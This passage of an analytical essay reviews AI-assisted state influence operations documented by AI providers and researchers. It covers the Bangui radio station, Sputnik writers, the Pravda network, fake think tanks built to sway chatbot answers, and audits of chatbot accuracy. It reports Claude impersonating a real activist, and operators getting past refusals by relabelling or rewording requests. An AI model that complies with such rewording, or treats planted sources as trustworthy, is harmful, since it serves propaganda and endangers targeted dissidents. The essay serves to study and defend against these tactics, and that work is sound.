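The UAE case is also awkward for Anthropic because Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's emirates, owns a small part of the company. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused Anthropic of a double standard because its May 2026 policy paper urged the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's without mentioning that one of its investors was an authoritarian monarchy.

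The accusation has looked somewhat weaker since September, when Anthropic publicly tied a covert campaign to that investor's government and banned the account. This is decent evidence, though only one case, that the company's investigators can act against a shareholder's interests.

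## Russian state media, front institutes and material planted for chatbots

The Iranian and Emirati operators produced plenty of material, but there is little evidence that many strangers read it. Several Russian operators could reach people more easily because they worked for a radio station or news agency that already had an audience. Others promoted a fake research institute or placed articles in real newspapers. Propagandists can also try to get their material into chatbots' answers, which doesn't require an account with an AI company.

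### A radio station in Bangui

After a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, Anthropic found and removed an account in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The account's Russian-speaking user supplied daily content to Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). Anthropic tracks the case as GTG-04001 and thinks the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, Wagner's former influence branch. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took over Politology in late 2023.

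The user chose the topics and talking points, most of which favoured Russia, Wagner and the country's government over France and the domestic opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that read like the work of a local journalist. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian state training programme for foreign reporters.

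Claude also did a lot of the station's personnel work. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal process. The user scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant, the user relabelled it in neutral terms and continued.

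Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to citing anonymous sources.

An earlier case shows why that refusal mattered. In May 2024 armed Wagner men seized Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation. Three days later, Radio Lengo Songo published his photo under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. All Eyes on Wagner and its media partners obtained leaked Politology documents that list 39 articles about him in African media, costing $22,750 in total, or roughly $580 each. Figueira says his captors beat him, and a court later sentenced him to ten years. He got out in April 2026. Politology used people and money to place the articles, and nothing in the account suggests that it needed AI.

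The same documents record about $1.5 million for influence work in the country from January to October 2024. The Figueira campaign included a round table, a letter to a committee of the US Congress and a "Death to Spies" motorcycle rally. A language model can make the scripts cheaper, but someone still has to pay for events like the rally.

Anthropic rated the radio operation Category Four on the Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it. But Anthropic gives no listener numbers.

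### Writers inside the state media

In a second case, GTG-24015, Anthropic removed four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency. A network of other outlets then repeated the stories so that they looked independently confirmed. The former editor also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

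A contractor used Claude to write Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. Another user, employed by a state-owned outlet, used it to write tickers, captions and voiceover scripts from Russian newswires and from SVR and Defence Ministry material. At least one of these went on air. Anthropic also found a Sputnik Africa post on X that matched Claude's text exactly.

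In one state-media case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic doesn't mention a refusal. Even if Claude had refused, an editor could have deleted the caveats in a few seconds, so a model's warnings offer little protection against a professional determined to ignore them.

Some of this work is hard to tell apart from ordinary journalism with a government slant. RT's viewers can find out that Russia funds it, so a caption writer at RT who uses Claude isn't hiding the sponsor from them, although he may be hiding who he is from Anthropic. The Spanish Telegram channel and the chain of outlets in Moldova are more clearly influence operations because they concealed where their claims came from.

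Anthropic says the widest genuine reach in its influence cases came where state media distributed the content. The French advertising agency's fake news sites got little response. A radio presenter in Bangui already has an audience, so the text only has to be good enough to keep it. This explanation is convincing, but few figures support it. Anthropic gives only one view count for the state-media writers, about 2,000 for a Telegram post, and can't tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

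### Rybar's sales pitches

The Rybar-linked user whose batch of tweets got uneven results was part of a larger group that OpenAI calls "Fish Food". Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The group used ChatGPT to write for Rybar's own accounts in Russian, English and Spanish, and to produce comments that appeared on accounts with no declared link to Rybar. In one set of four Telegram posts, all written by ChatGPT, two quoted the other two, which would have looked to a reader like several people discussing the news.

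The main user also worked on proposals to sell covert campaigns in Africa. One listed services for unnamed clients, such as running social media accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. Another described an election interference team with a network of local agents. Notes on Madagascar included the idea of inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, which is plausible given what Politology spent in the Central African Republic. But OpenAI found no activity on the ground matching these proposals, and the user may never have sold any of them.

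OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three and a much smaller operation, "No Bell", at the low end of Category Four. The user behind "No Bell", probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics that appeared on African news websites, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", an apparently invented scholar with 53 articles online. One argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user explained that the aim was to antagonise President Trump's team. The operation's most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but the news websites that published the articles already had readers.

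Iranian operators have used the same method on a larger scale. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) cites an October 2026 OpenAI report on their attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world.

The No Bell user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, uses open-source models. Neither case shows Russian operators using Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, though they could easily do so. The evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence that Chinese operators use American models.

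### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. Three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute wrote one of these, on migration governance, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

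The institute produced its own index of national sovereignty, which made Russia look good and Western countries look weak. Some of the writing seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. An article on Germany, for instance, mentioned a "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call a coalition of socialists, liberals and greens a traffic-light coalition.

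The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers, attributed to invented authors, on real academic hosting sites. The institute disputed press coverage of the case in an angry statement that no named person signed.

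OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the institute's site, German-language posts for a Telegram channel and summaries of other channels in Russian, and to make some logos. The articles and country reports did not come from OpenAI's models. People did most of the work, largely by copying, so the council's article overstates OpenAI's findings when it describes the operators as using ChatGPT to build the institute.

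Most of the posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It is unclear who was behind the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

A website full of copied scholarship can look reliable both to people and to software that judges a page by its citations and format. This may make the site worth the effort even though it has so few readers.

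### How published material gets into an answer

Published material can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or through live search.

A developer trains a model by collecting a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting the model's parameters to better predict what comes next. A claim that appears in many of the documents becomes more likely to appear in the model's answers. Planting claims this way is slow, because the text has no effect until the developer trains a new model, and the developer can remove suspicious websites from the data first.

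Live search is faster because the chatbot finds relevant pages, reads some of them and writes an answer from them. A false story published in the morning can therefore affect an answer that afternoon without any change to the model. The story's effect depends on what else the search finds. There are thousands of good sources about a president, but if someone asks about an invented scandal involving a village mayor, the only pages about it may come from the people who made it up. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void.

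An operator can plant material on the web without prompting the chatbot, so the provider has no prompt to examine and no account to ban. Threat reports of the kind that exposed Rybar will not cover this work unless the operator also uses the provider's model to do it.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on training data. In a large open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These were only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

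The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in different languages. In a blind test, nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. In a test across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom, although this result is only a correlation.

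Commercial models are trained on state media mixed with far more text from other sources, so 6,400 documents would probably affect them much less. But the problem seems to persist in newer models. Messing, one of the study's authors, reports that current models complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates than the models originally tested.

The Chinese state wrote most of this material for Chinese readers, long before chatbots were popular, so its effect on models is probably a by-product. The study also measures a general slant in tone rather than whether a model repeats a particular lie. Chinese and Russian officials worry that Western models carry Western values, and the study is decent evidence that a government that controls its press can influence models too.

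### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network began in April 2022. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in 2024 and identified its administrator as TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and was publishing around 3.6 million articles a year. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* now puts the number of sites at nearly 300.

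The sites have few human readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month and that the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, inferred that the intended audience was software and named the tactic "LLM grooming". In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives.

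This suggests what TigerWeb intended but doesn't prove it. NewsGuard doesn't identify Dougan as running the network, and a contractor might publish millions of articles just because the client wants a high volume.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked every chatbot whether the claim was true (an "innocent" prompt), asked about it as if it were true ("leading"), and asked for misinformation ("malign"). The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Fifty-six responses linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

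A second group of researchers ran a similar test on April 22, 2025, and found a much lower rate of support for false claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Misinformation Review, reports that they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, with four separate runs of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Another test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used claims from Russia, China and Iran.

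| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each asked three ways | 10 | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, each asked two ways | 6 | 180 | About three-quarters debunked the claim |

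Much of the gap between the first two tests probably comes from their methods. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for misinformation, and if these usually worked, they could account for most of the 34%. NewsGuard's article gives no separate results for its three prompt styles. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation when the chatbot repeated a claim with a warning attached. The second study had no prompts that asked for misinformation, and three of its 13 prompts concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, ten in all, and companies had almost seven weeks after its article was published to fix the problems.

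For someone who asks an honest question, 5% is probably closer to the true rate than 34%. Neither figure estimates how often people encounter Russian propaganda in a chatbot, because both studies deliberately used prompts about it. The second study also has fewer than 416 independent tests, because it repeated the same 13 prompts.

### Grooming or data voids

The Harvard study concludes that data voids explain the failures better than grooming does. Nearly all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow prompts about details missing from mainstream coverage, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About ten presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports",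 which is misleading because the sites belong to a propaganda network.

This is good evidence against the idea that millions of articles have changed what the models treat as true. It's weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation because, as the paper accepts, people can create data voids on purpose. Someone who invents a story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered, then supplies the only pages about it. When chatbots use live search, successful grooming may simply consist of filling such voids.

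The 2026 test supports the emphasis on sources. NPR found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both, and most of Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, who led the study of the Russian site DC Weekly, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave more inaccurate information where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

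NPR's result doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because the claims were different and nobody used malign prompts. NPR's test was also stricter in one respect, because it counted muddled answers as failures. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some "failed" answers gave users helpful links. The objection about rarity is fair, but in one muddled answer Meta AI attributed an invented story to a real French magazine and put its caveats in the sixth paragraph, where many users would never see them.

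Decode39 reports that Claude also repeated a false claim when NewsGuard asked about it in an audit. The claim was that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing a river into Hungary to avoid the draft, and eleven sites in the Pravda network had amplified it. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths at all of the country's borders in four years.

Developers can leave such sites out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. The effect is limited, because the network keeps adding domains and the same claims appear on the sites it copies from. The claims can also enter training data through sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, and Wikipedia is among the most popular sources of training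 data.

### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably a deepfake. It had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The man whose identity the video used said he was not the person in it, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that similar videos attacked a second Democratic Senate candidate.

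Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes NewsGuard tests in which Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim by the next morning. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter.

This happened too quickly for training data to be the cause, so live search is the likely route. On the first morning, posts repeated the accusation and very little reporting refuted it. A chatbot probably couldn't have settled the question by examining the video, either. Ahmed reports that in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, most chatbots consistently pushed back on familiar election conspiracies but could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own.

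The council's article argues that a chatbot's answer has an authority that a social media post lacks, and can reach a much broader audience. The claim about authority is plausible, because a person who asks Gemini is often checking something he already doubts. The claim about reach lacks evidence. NewsGuard had to ask about the accusation to get the false answer, and nobody has published how many voters did the same. The only audience figure is the 850,000 views on X.

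It also isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The group made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz during the 2024 campaign, and a video that spreads on X is useful to it whether or not the claim appears in Gemini's answers. The article recommends that chatbots alert users when information on a subject is new or comes from very few sources, as many search engines do. This makes sense whether or not the group was targeting chatbots.

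### An institute that Israel paid for

Israel has paid for websites with the stated purpose of changing chatbots' answers, so the method isn't only Russian. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank and published more than 100 reports in under a month in the summer of 2026. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes them as AI-written. The American advertising firm Piro created the institute and has received $900,000 from the Israeli government through the French company Havas Media, according to Responsible Statecraft. A NewsGuard analyst told the magazine that the articles have the statistics and citations that language models favour.

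The evidence of intent is stronger here than for the Pravda network because part of it is in a contract. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* quotes an agreement between Havas and another American firm in the same campaign, which promises websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes another contractor that built nine websites for AI systems to pick up, then built an imitation AI platform to test whether the material would surface. The test results may not carry over to commercial chatbots, which choose their sources in ways that outsiders can't fully reproduce.

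The Hanover Institute and the Burke Institute both pose as centres of independent research, and someone who saw either in a chatbot's sources would have little reason to suspect that a government was behind it. The Burke Institute is the more secretive of the two and has never named its founder or leader. The Hanover Institute's article on campus antisemitism, *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), appears with a Justice Department stamp dated August 7 in the public register where American law requires firms working for foreign governments to file what they distribute. A company that wanted its chatbot to warn users about such sources could start by checking that register.

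## What the documented cases have in common, and what they cannot show

Operators working for rival governments used AI models for very similar tasks, and so did several people with no known government backing. The table lists the 16 influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described in four reports published between February and September 2026. The last column gives the companies' Breakout Scale ratings.

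| Operator | Institution or client | What the model did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behind the Takaichi campaign | Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports; refused to plan the campaign | Unrated; almost no views |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Probably a private firm with provincial government clients | Comments, comic strips, work reports | Unrated; little engagement |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Unknown, possibly police | Comments, cartoons, work reports | One |
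| Three Iranian users | State propaganda bodies | Manuals, plans, posts in six languages | Three |
| "Deadshot" user | UAE government officials | Briefings, personal files, UN testimony | Three |
| Media coordinator in Bangui | Politology, under Russian foreign intelligence | Radio scripts, contracts, staff scoring | Four |
| Four state-media writers | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | Articles, translations, captions | Unrated; some of it aired |
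| "Fish Food" | Rybar | Posts in three languages, sales proposals | Three (top end) |
| "No Bell", probably Russia | Unknown | Long articles, social media posts | Four (low end) |
| Burke Institute promoters, Russia | Unknown | Posts, replies, logos | Three (low end) |
| Mojahedin supporters (GTG-84006) | Media outlets of an Iranian exile movement | Profiles, live impersonation, posts | Two |
| French advertising agency (GTG-54002) | LKM Company, for unknown clients | News articles in about 20 languages | Two |
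| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Istanbul | Voter targeting, software for fake accounts, false dossiers | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake-news producer | One person; no proven party link | Headlines, false stories, image prompts | Three |
| Kenyan marketer | Unknown | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| "Trolling Stone", several countries | Supporters of an alleged cult leader, and a for-hire firm | Articles, translations, comments | Four (low end) |

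All 16 operators used a model to write or edit text, and at least half used it to work across languages. About half also used it for office work such as status reports, contracts and sales proposals. Fluent writing in many languages is one of the seven abilities that the military texts assume. Office work isn't among them, perhaps because officers who write about future war give little thought to routine administration.

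The more ambitious abilities are much rarer. Several operators ran invented personas or kept files on politicians, but only the Malaysian platform and the Mojahedin supporters sorted large numbers of ordinary people into groups, apparently to target them. Only the Mojahedin supporters held live conversations under a stolen identity. Neither company describes an operator checking whether anyone had changed their mind, or using a model to predict a particular leader's decision, as reflexive control would require.

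Operators used AI to profile people more often in the cases that Anthropic classifies as surveillance than in those aimed at persuasion. One Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

In principle, the Malaysian platform had most of a complete cycle. Its operators loaded census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty. Dashboards then tracked likes and views. But the platform also let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. A campaign that used those view counts to adjust its messages would be reacting to views it had generated itself.

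### The nearest match to a closed loop

GTG-84006, the operation closest to the plan that Chen's team published in Wuhan, had no known connection to China or to any army. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and its political front, the National Council of Resistance. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media outlets.

The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels to build profiles of people inside Iran, whom they grouped by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. These profiles closely resemble the "user portraits" in the Chinese plan.

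They then used Claude to talk to some of the people they were studying. Claude imitated a real activist on Telegram, and as far as Anthropic knows, his contacts didn't notice. To reach larger audiences, the operators ran networks of Instagram accounts and tailored the content to different groups. Early posts avoided naming the Mojahedin. Animated avatars with Persian voices, made to look like ordinary Iranians, promoted the political programme of the council's president, Maryam Rajavi.

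The group's shared AI agent, called Viktor, could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

It's less clear whether the operators learned from people's responses. Anthropic writes that the 52,000 messages came from "these conversations" but doesn't specify which ones. If those conversations included replies to the false activist, the operators were studying how their targets reacted, as the Chinese plan recommends. But Anthropic doesn't describe them changing their approach as a result. The case study's title also says that the operation recruited inside Iran, but the text doesn't mention any recruits.

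Even so, an exile movement using a commercial AI model assembled more of the Chinese plan than any Chinese operator in the published cases, with the possible exception of the recruiter who targeted Uyghurs in Syria.

The operation could also do harm without persuading anyone. If Iran's security services obtained a file that sorted people by politics and arrest history, they could use it to find and jail those people.

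### Nearly 9,000 articles and few readers

The French agency's operation, GTG-54002, produced far more text with far less attention to individuals. LKM Company published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Claude wrote some from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, with a political slant for each national audience. The agency added invented bylines, and more than 250 fake X accounts commented on the articles.

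Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A government promoting its own message would have little reason to do this, but a company selling to any paying client would. Anthropic couldn't identify the clients, but it found signs that some had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). The network generally supported the Congolese government. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, though the 318 articles about the DRC were less than 4% of the total.

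Anthropic's claim that it stopped the network early, before the network could build a real audience, is a bit generous to the company. The agency registered its sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had several months to find readers and mostly failed.

However, the agency also designed the articles to improve the sites' search rankings, and counting likes and replies would miss any readers who found them through search.

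### How far to trust the reports

The 16 cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is, because the companies chose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found. This selection probably makes operators look more sophisticated than they usually are. Closed loops are scarce even in these cases, which is decent evidence that they are rare among the operators these companies catch, but little evidence about the operators they miss.

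Each company also sees only what happens on its own models. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the Burke Institute's promoters using AI-generated photos and face-to-camera videos of invented analysts and journalists. OpenAI doesn't mention the photos or videos, so they may have come from another company's model. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, although Claude didn't generate images. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

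Some of the evidence comes only from the operators themselves. The Malaysian dashboards recorded millions of views for one official, which Anthropic couldn't verify. In other cases, the AI provider doesn't know whether anyone used the drafts. OpenAI, for example, banned accounts, probably in China, that had drafted emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, but it couldn't establish whether anyone sent them.

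The companies have political as well as commercial interests. OpenAI introduces its report on the data centre campaign by describing its mission as building "democratic AI", and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Neither company attributes any of the 16 operations to the US government, although the American military has run covert campaigns and looked for AI tools to support them. The military may use other systems, or the companies may have found nothing to report, and an outsider can't tell which.

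The best check on these problems is a second organisation with different data. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after a tip from OpenAI, and outside investigators alerted Anthropic to the operation in Bangui. A second source helps establish that an operation existed and who ran it. It does not show what the operation achieved, because neither the provider's drafts nor the platform's view counts record what readers believed before or after.

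### What Google, Microsoft and Meta report

Google's findings are close to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that influence operators were using AI for research, writing and adapting material to local audiences, and that none of this had given them "breakthrough capabilities". The group had reached a similar conclusion in February. But it hadn't found the generated content anywhere online, so its conclusion is based on what operators asked the AI for and doesn't show how audiences reacted. The group separately found a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that probably used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists.

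Microsoft reported identifying more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over ten times the number two years earlier (Zhou 2025, *Microsoft*). This increase in output may have had no effect on readers.

In 2024 a Meta policy director said the company was not seeing generative AI used in "terribly sophisticated ways", according to Dawn. But by August 2026, every influence network in Meta's report used it in some form. Meta still finds these networks mainly through their behaviour, such as coordination between accounts, which better writing does little to hide. It has not yet seen their operators use autonomous agents extensively.

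Some of the audiences in Meta's report are much larger than the providers' cases would lead one to expect. A for-hire network in Israel had about 248,000 Instagram followers. Another, run from France and Spain and probably by freelancers working for Russians, had about 184,000 followers on its Facebook pages. The Burke Institute's operation had roughly 200 on each platform. All three used AI, so AI alone can't explain the difference. (Some followers may not be real people, since the Israeli network ran automated accounts to boost its own engagement.)

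Meta also found an operation that asked people for their opinions, which happened in none of the 16 cases. ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, promoted the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to Americans while distributing surveys on whether they viewed him positively. This resembles the feedback that the Chinese plan calls for, although Russian military writing on AI barely discusses such feedback. Many surveys in the wider campaign used leading questions, and the operators advertised the results as reliable statistics. Meta doesn't say that AI analysed the answers.

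### Is the low reach reassuring?

These cases could be read as evidence that the threat is overstated. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* says in its headline that the data centre campaign "achieved basically nothing", and the same is true of many of the other campaigns in the table. Early bans can't fully explain this, because the campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT and still reached almost nobody.

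Defenders of the reports can answer that AI could produce more successes by increasing the number of posts, even if most still fail. If AI let the Chinese police unit publish ten times as many posts on Western platforms with the same success rate, its modest successes might rise from under 150 to as many as 1,500. But the rate would probably fall, because platforms look for this kind of mass posting.

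OpenAI argues instead that the Burke Institute matters because its operators built infrastructure they could expand later. This is possible, but one could say the same of any failed operation. The argument would be more convincing if investigators could point to several fake institutes that began with 200 followers and later became influential.

Low reach is therefore fairly reassuring about mass posting, but much less so about operations aimed at particular people, such as the false activist's contacts in Iran or the informants sought by the recruiter in Syria, who needed only a few.

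The published cases may also show only the careless operators, because the best ones run open-weight models on their own machines. This has some support, since the Chinese police reports mention local models and Recorded Future says the Russian network CopyCop uses open-source ones. But a local model doesn't make an operator competent, and if the Takaichi campaign used one, it didn't help much.

Social media platforms provide a partial test, because they can catch a network whichever model wrote its posts. The large audiences that Meta found suggest that the providers' reports miss important operations, but they don't show that local models are the reason. The Israeli network, one of the more automated in Meta's report, generated its comments through an AI platform's API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model. That sounds more like a hosted service than a model on the operators'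 own computers.

This test doesn't work well for private messages. An operator who used a local model to talk to 50 people on Telegram would leave no prompts for a provider to find and few public posts for a platform to examine. Any dangerous operations that nobody has detected are more likely to look like this than like a thousand fake accounts praising a politician.

### What refusals and bans achieve

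Refusals seldom ended an operation in these cases. After Claude identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as political defamation, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued building. Refusals probably matter more when the operator cannot do the work himself, as with the recruiter in Syria who spoke no Arabic.

A ban is also easy to get around if another account or model is available. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a warning from OpenAI about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after being removed. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a professional trade in anonymous access to leading models, supported by automated account registration, so a lost account may be cheap to replace.

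Social media companies have dealt with this problem for longer than AI model providers. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, disappeared from Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. The organisations behind it had also started several smaller campaigns. Meta concludes that disruption raises an operator's costs but rarely eliminates the threat, and argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of the campaigns. The second claim is plausible, though Meta has an obvious interest in believing it.

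Switching models also has drawbacks. The replacement may write worse Persian, and someone who moves to a local model has to buy or rent the hardware and keep it running. These drawbacks are trivial for a person who needs 50 tweets. They are more serious for a group whose whole operation depends on a shared agent with months of stored instructions, although the group can transfer those instructions to the new model.

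The information from an investigation may be more useful than the ban. After OpenAI told Meta about the Burke Institute, Meta removed 24 accounts and pages that OpenAI could not remove. If the promoters had used only local models, OpenAI would have had no prompts to investigate and no information to share with Meta.

Companies therefore have some reason not to ban an operator as soon as they notice him. The Chinese police user's later editing requests gave investigators the hashtag they needed to find the Takaichi campaign. A ban in mid-October would probably have kept the campaign's origin secret. But while a company watches, its model may keep editing reports for people who harass dissidents.

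## What usage policies and military contracts say about influence operations

A provider needs a rule to justify refusing a request or banning an account. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their rules in the autumn of 2026, and both now forbid ordinary customers from running covert influence operations, regardless of who they work for. Governments can get different terms, which are mostly secret. The published parts contain almost nothing about influence operations abroad.

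### Anthropic's rules on deception

A new section on deceptive campaigns took effect in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on November 12. The table lists the section's six rules alongside cases from earlier in 2026.

| What Anthropic bans | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| Fake personas, outlets or organisations that mislead people about who is speaking or how many people agree | The French agency's 70 news sites |
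| Hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials | UN testimony that left out the UAE |
| Spreading content through outlets that only look independent | The outlets that repeated Sputnik Moldova's stories |
| Planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems | The Hanover Institute |
| Building tools for deceptive campaigns | The Malaysian election platform |
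| Selling such services or raising money for them | Rybar's proposals for Africa |

(The cases only illustrate the rules. Rybar's proposals went through ChatGPT, for example.)

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited all this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies to commercial as well as political deception.

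Operators who hide their sponsor break these rules even if everything they publish is true. A separate section on disinformation bans misleading content, including content a government publishes under its own name. Neither section prohibits helping a foreign ministry with an honest speech.

Read literally, the disinformation rules also forbid much ordinary military deception. False reports that send an enemy's reserves to the wrong border, for example, are misleading information about events, and the policy has no exception for deceiving soldiers. An army that wanted Claude's help with such deception would need its own contract.

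Anthropic has loosened its rules on open political work. Its older policies banned all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped that ban because it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, but kept restrictions on targeting voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the November policy also ended the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

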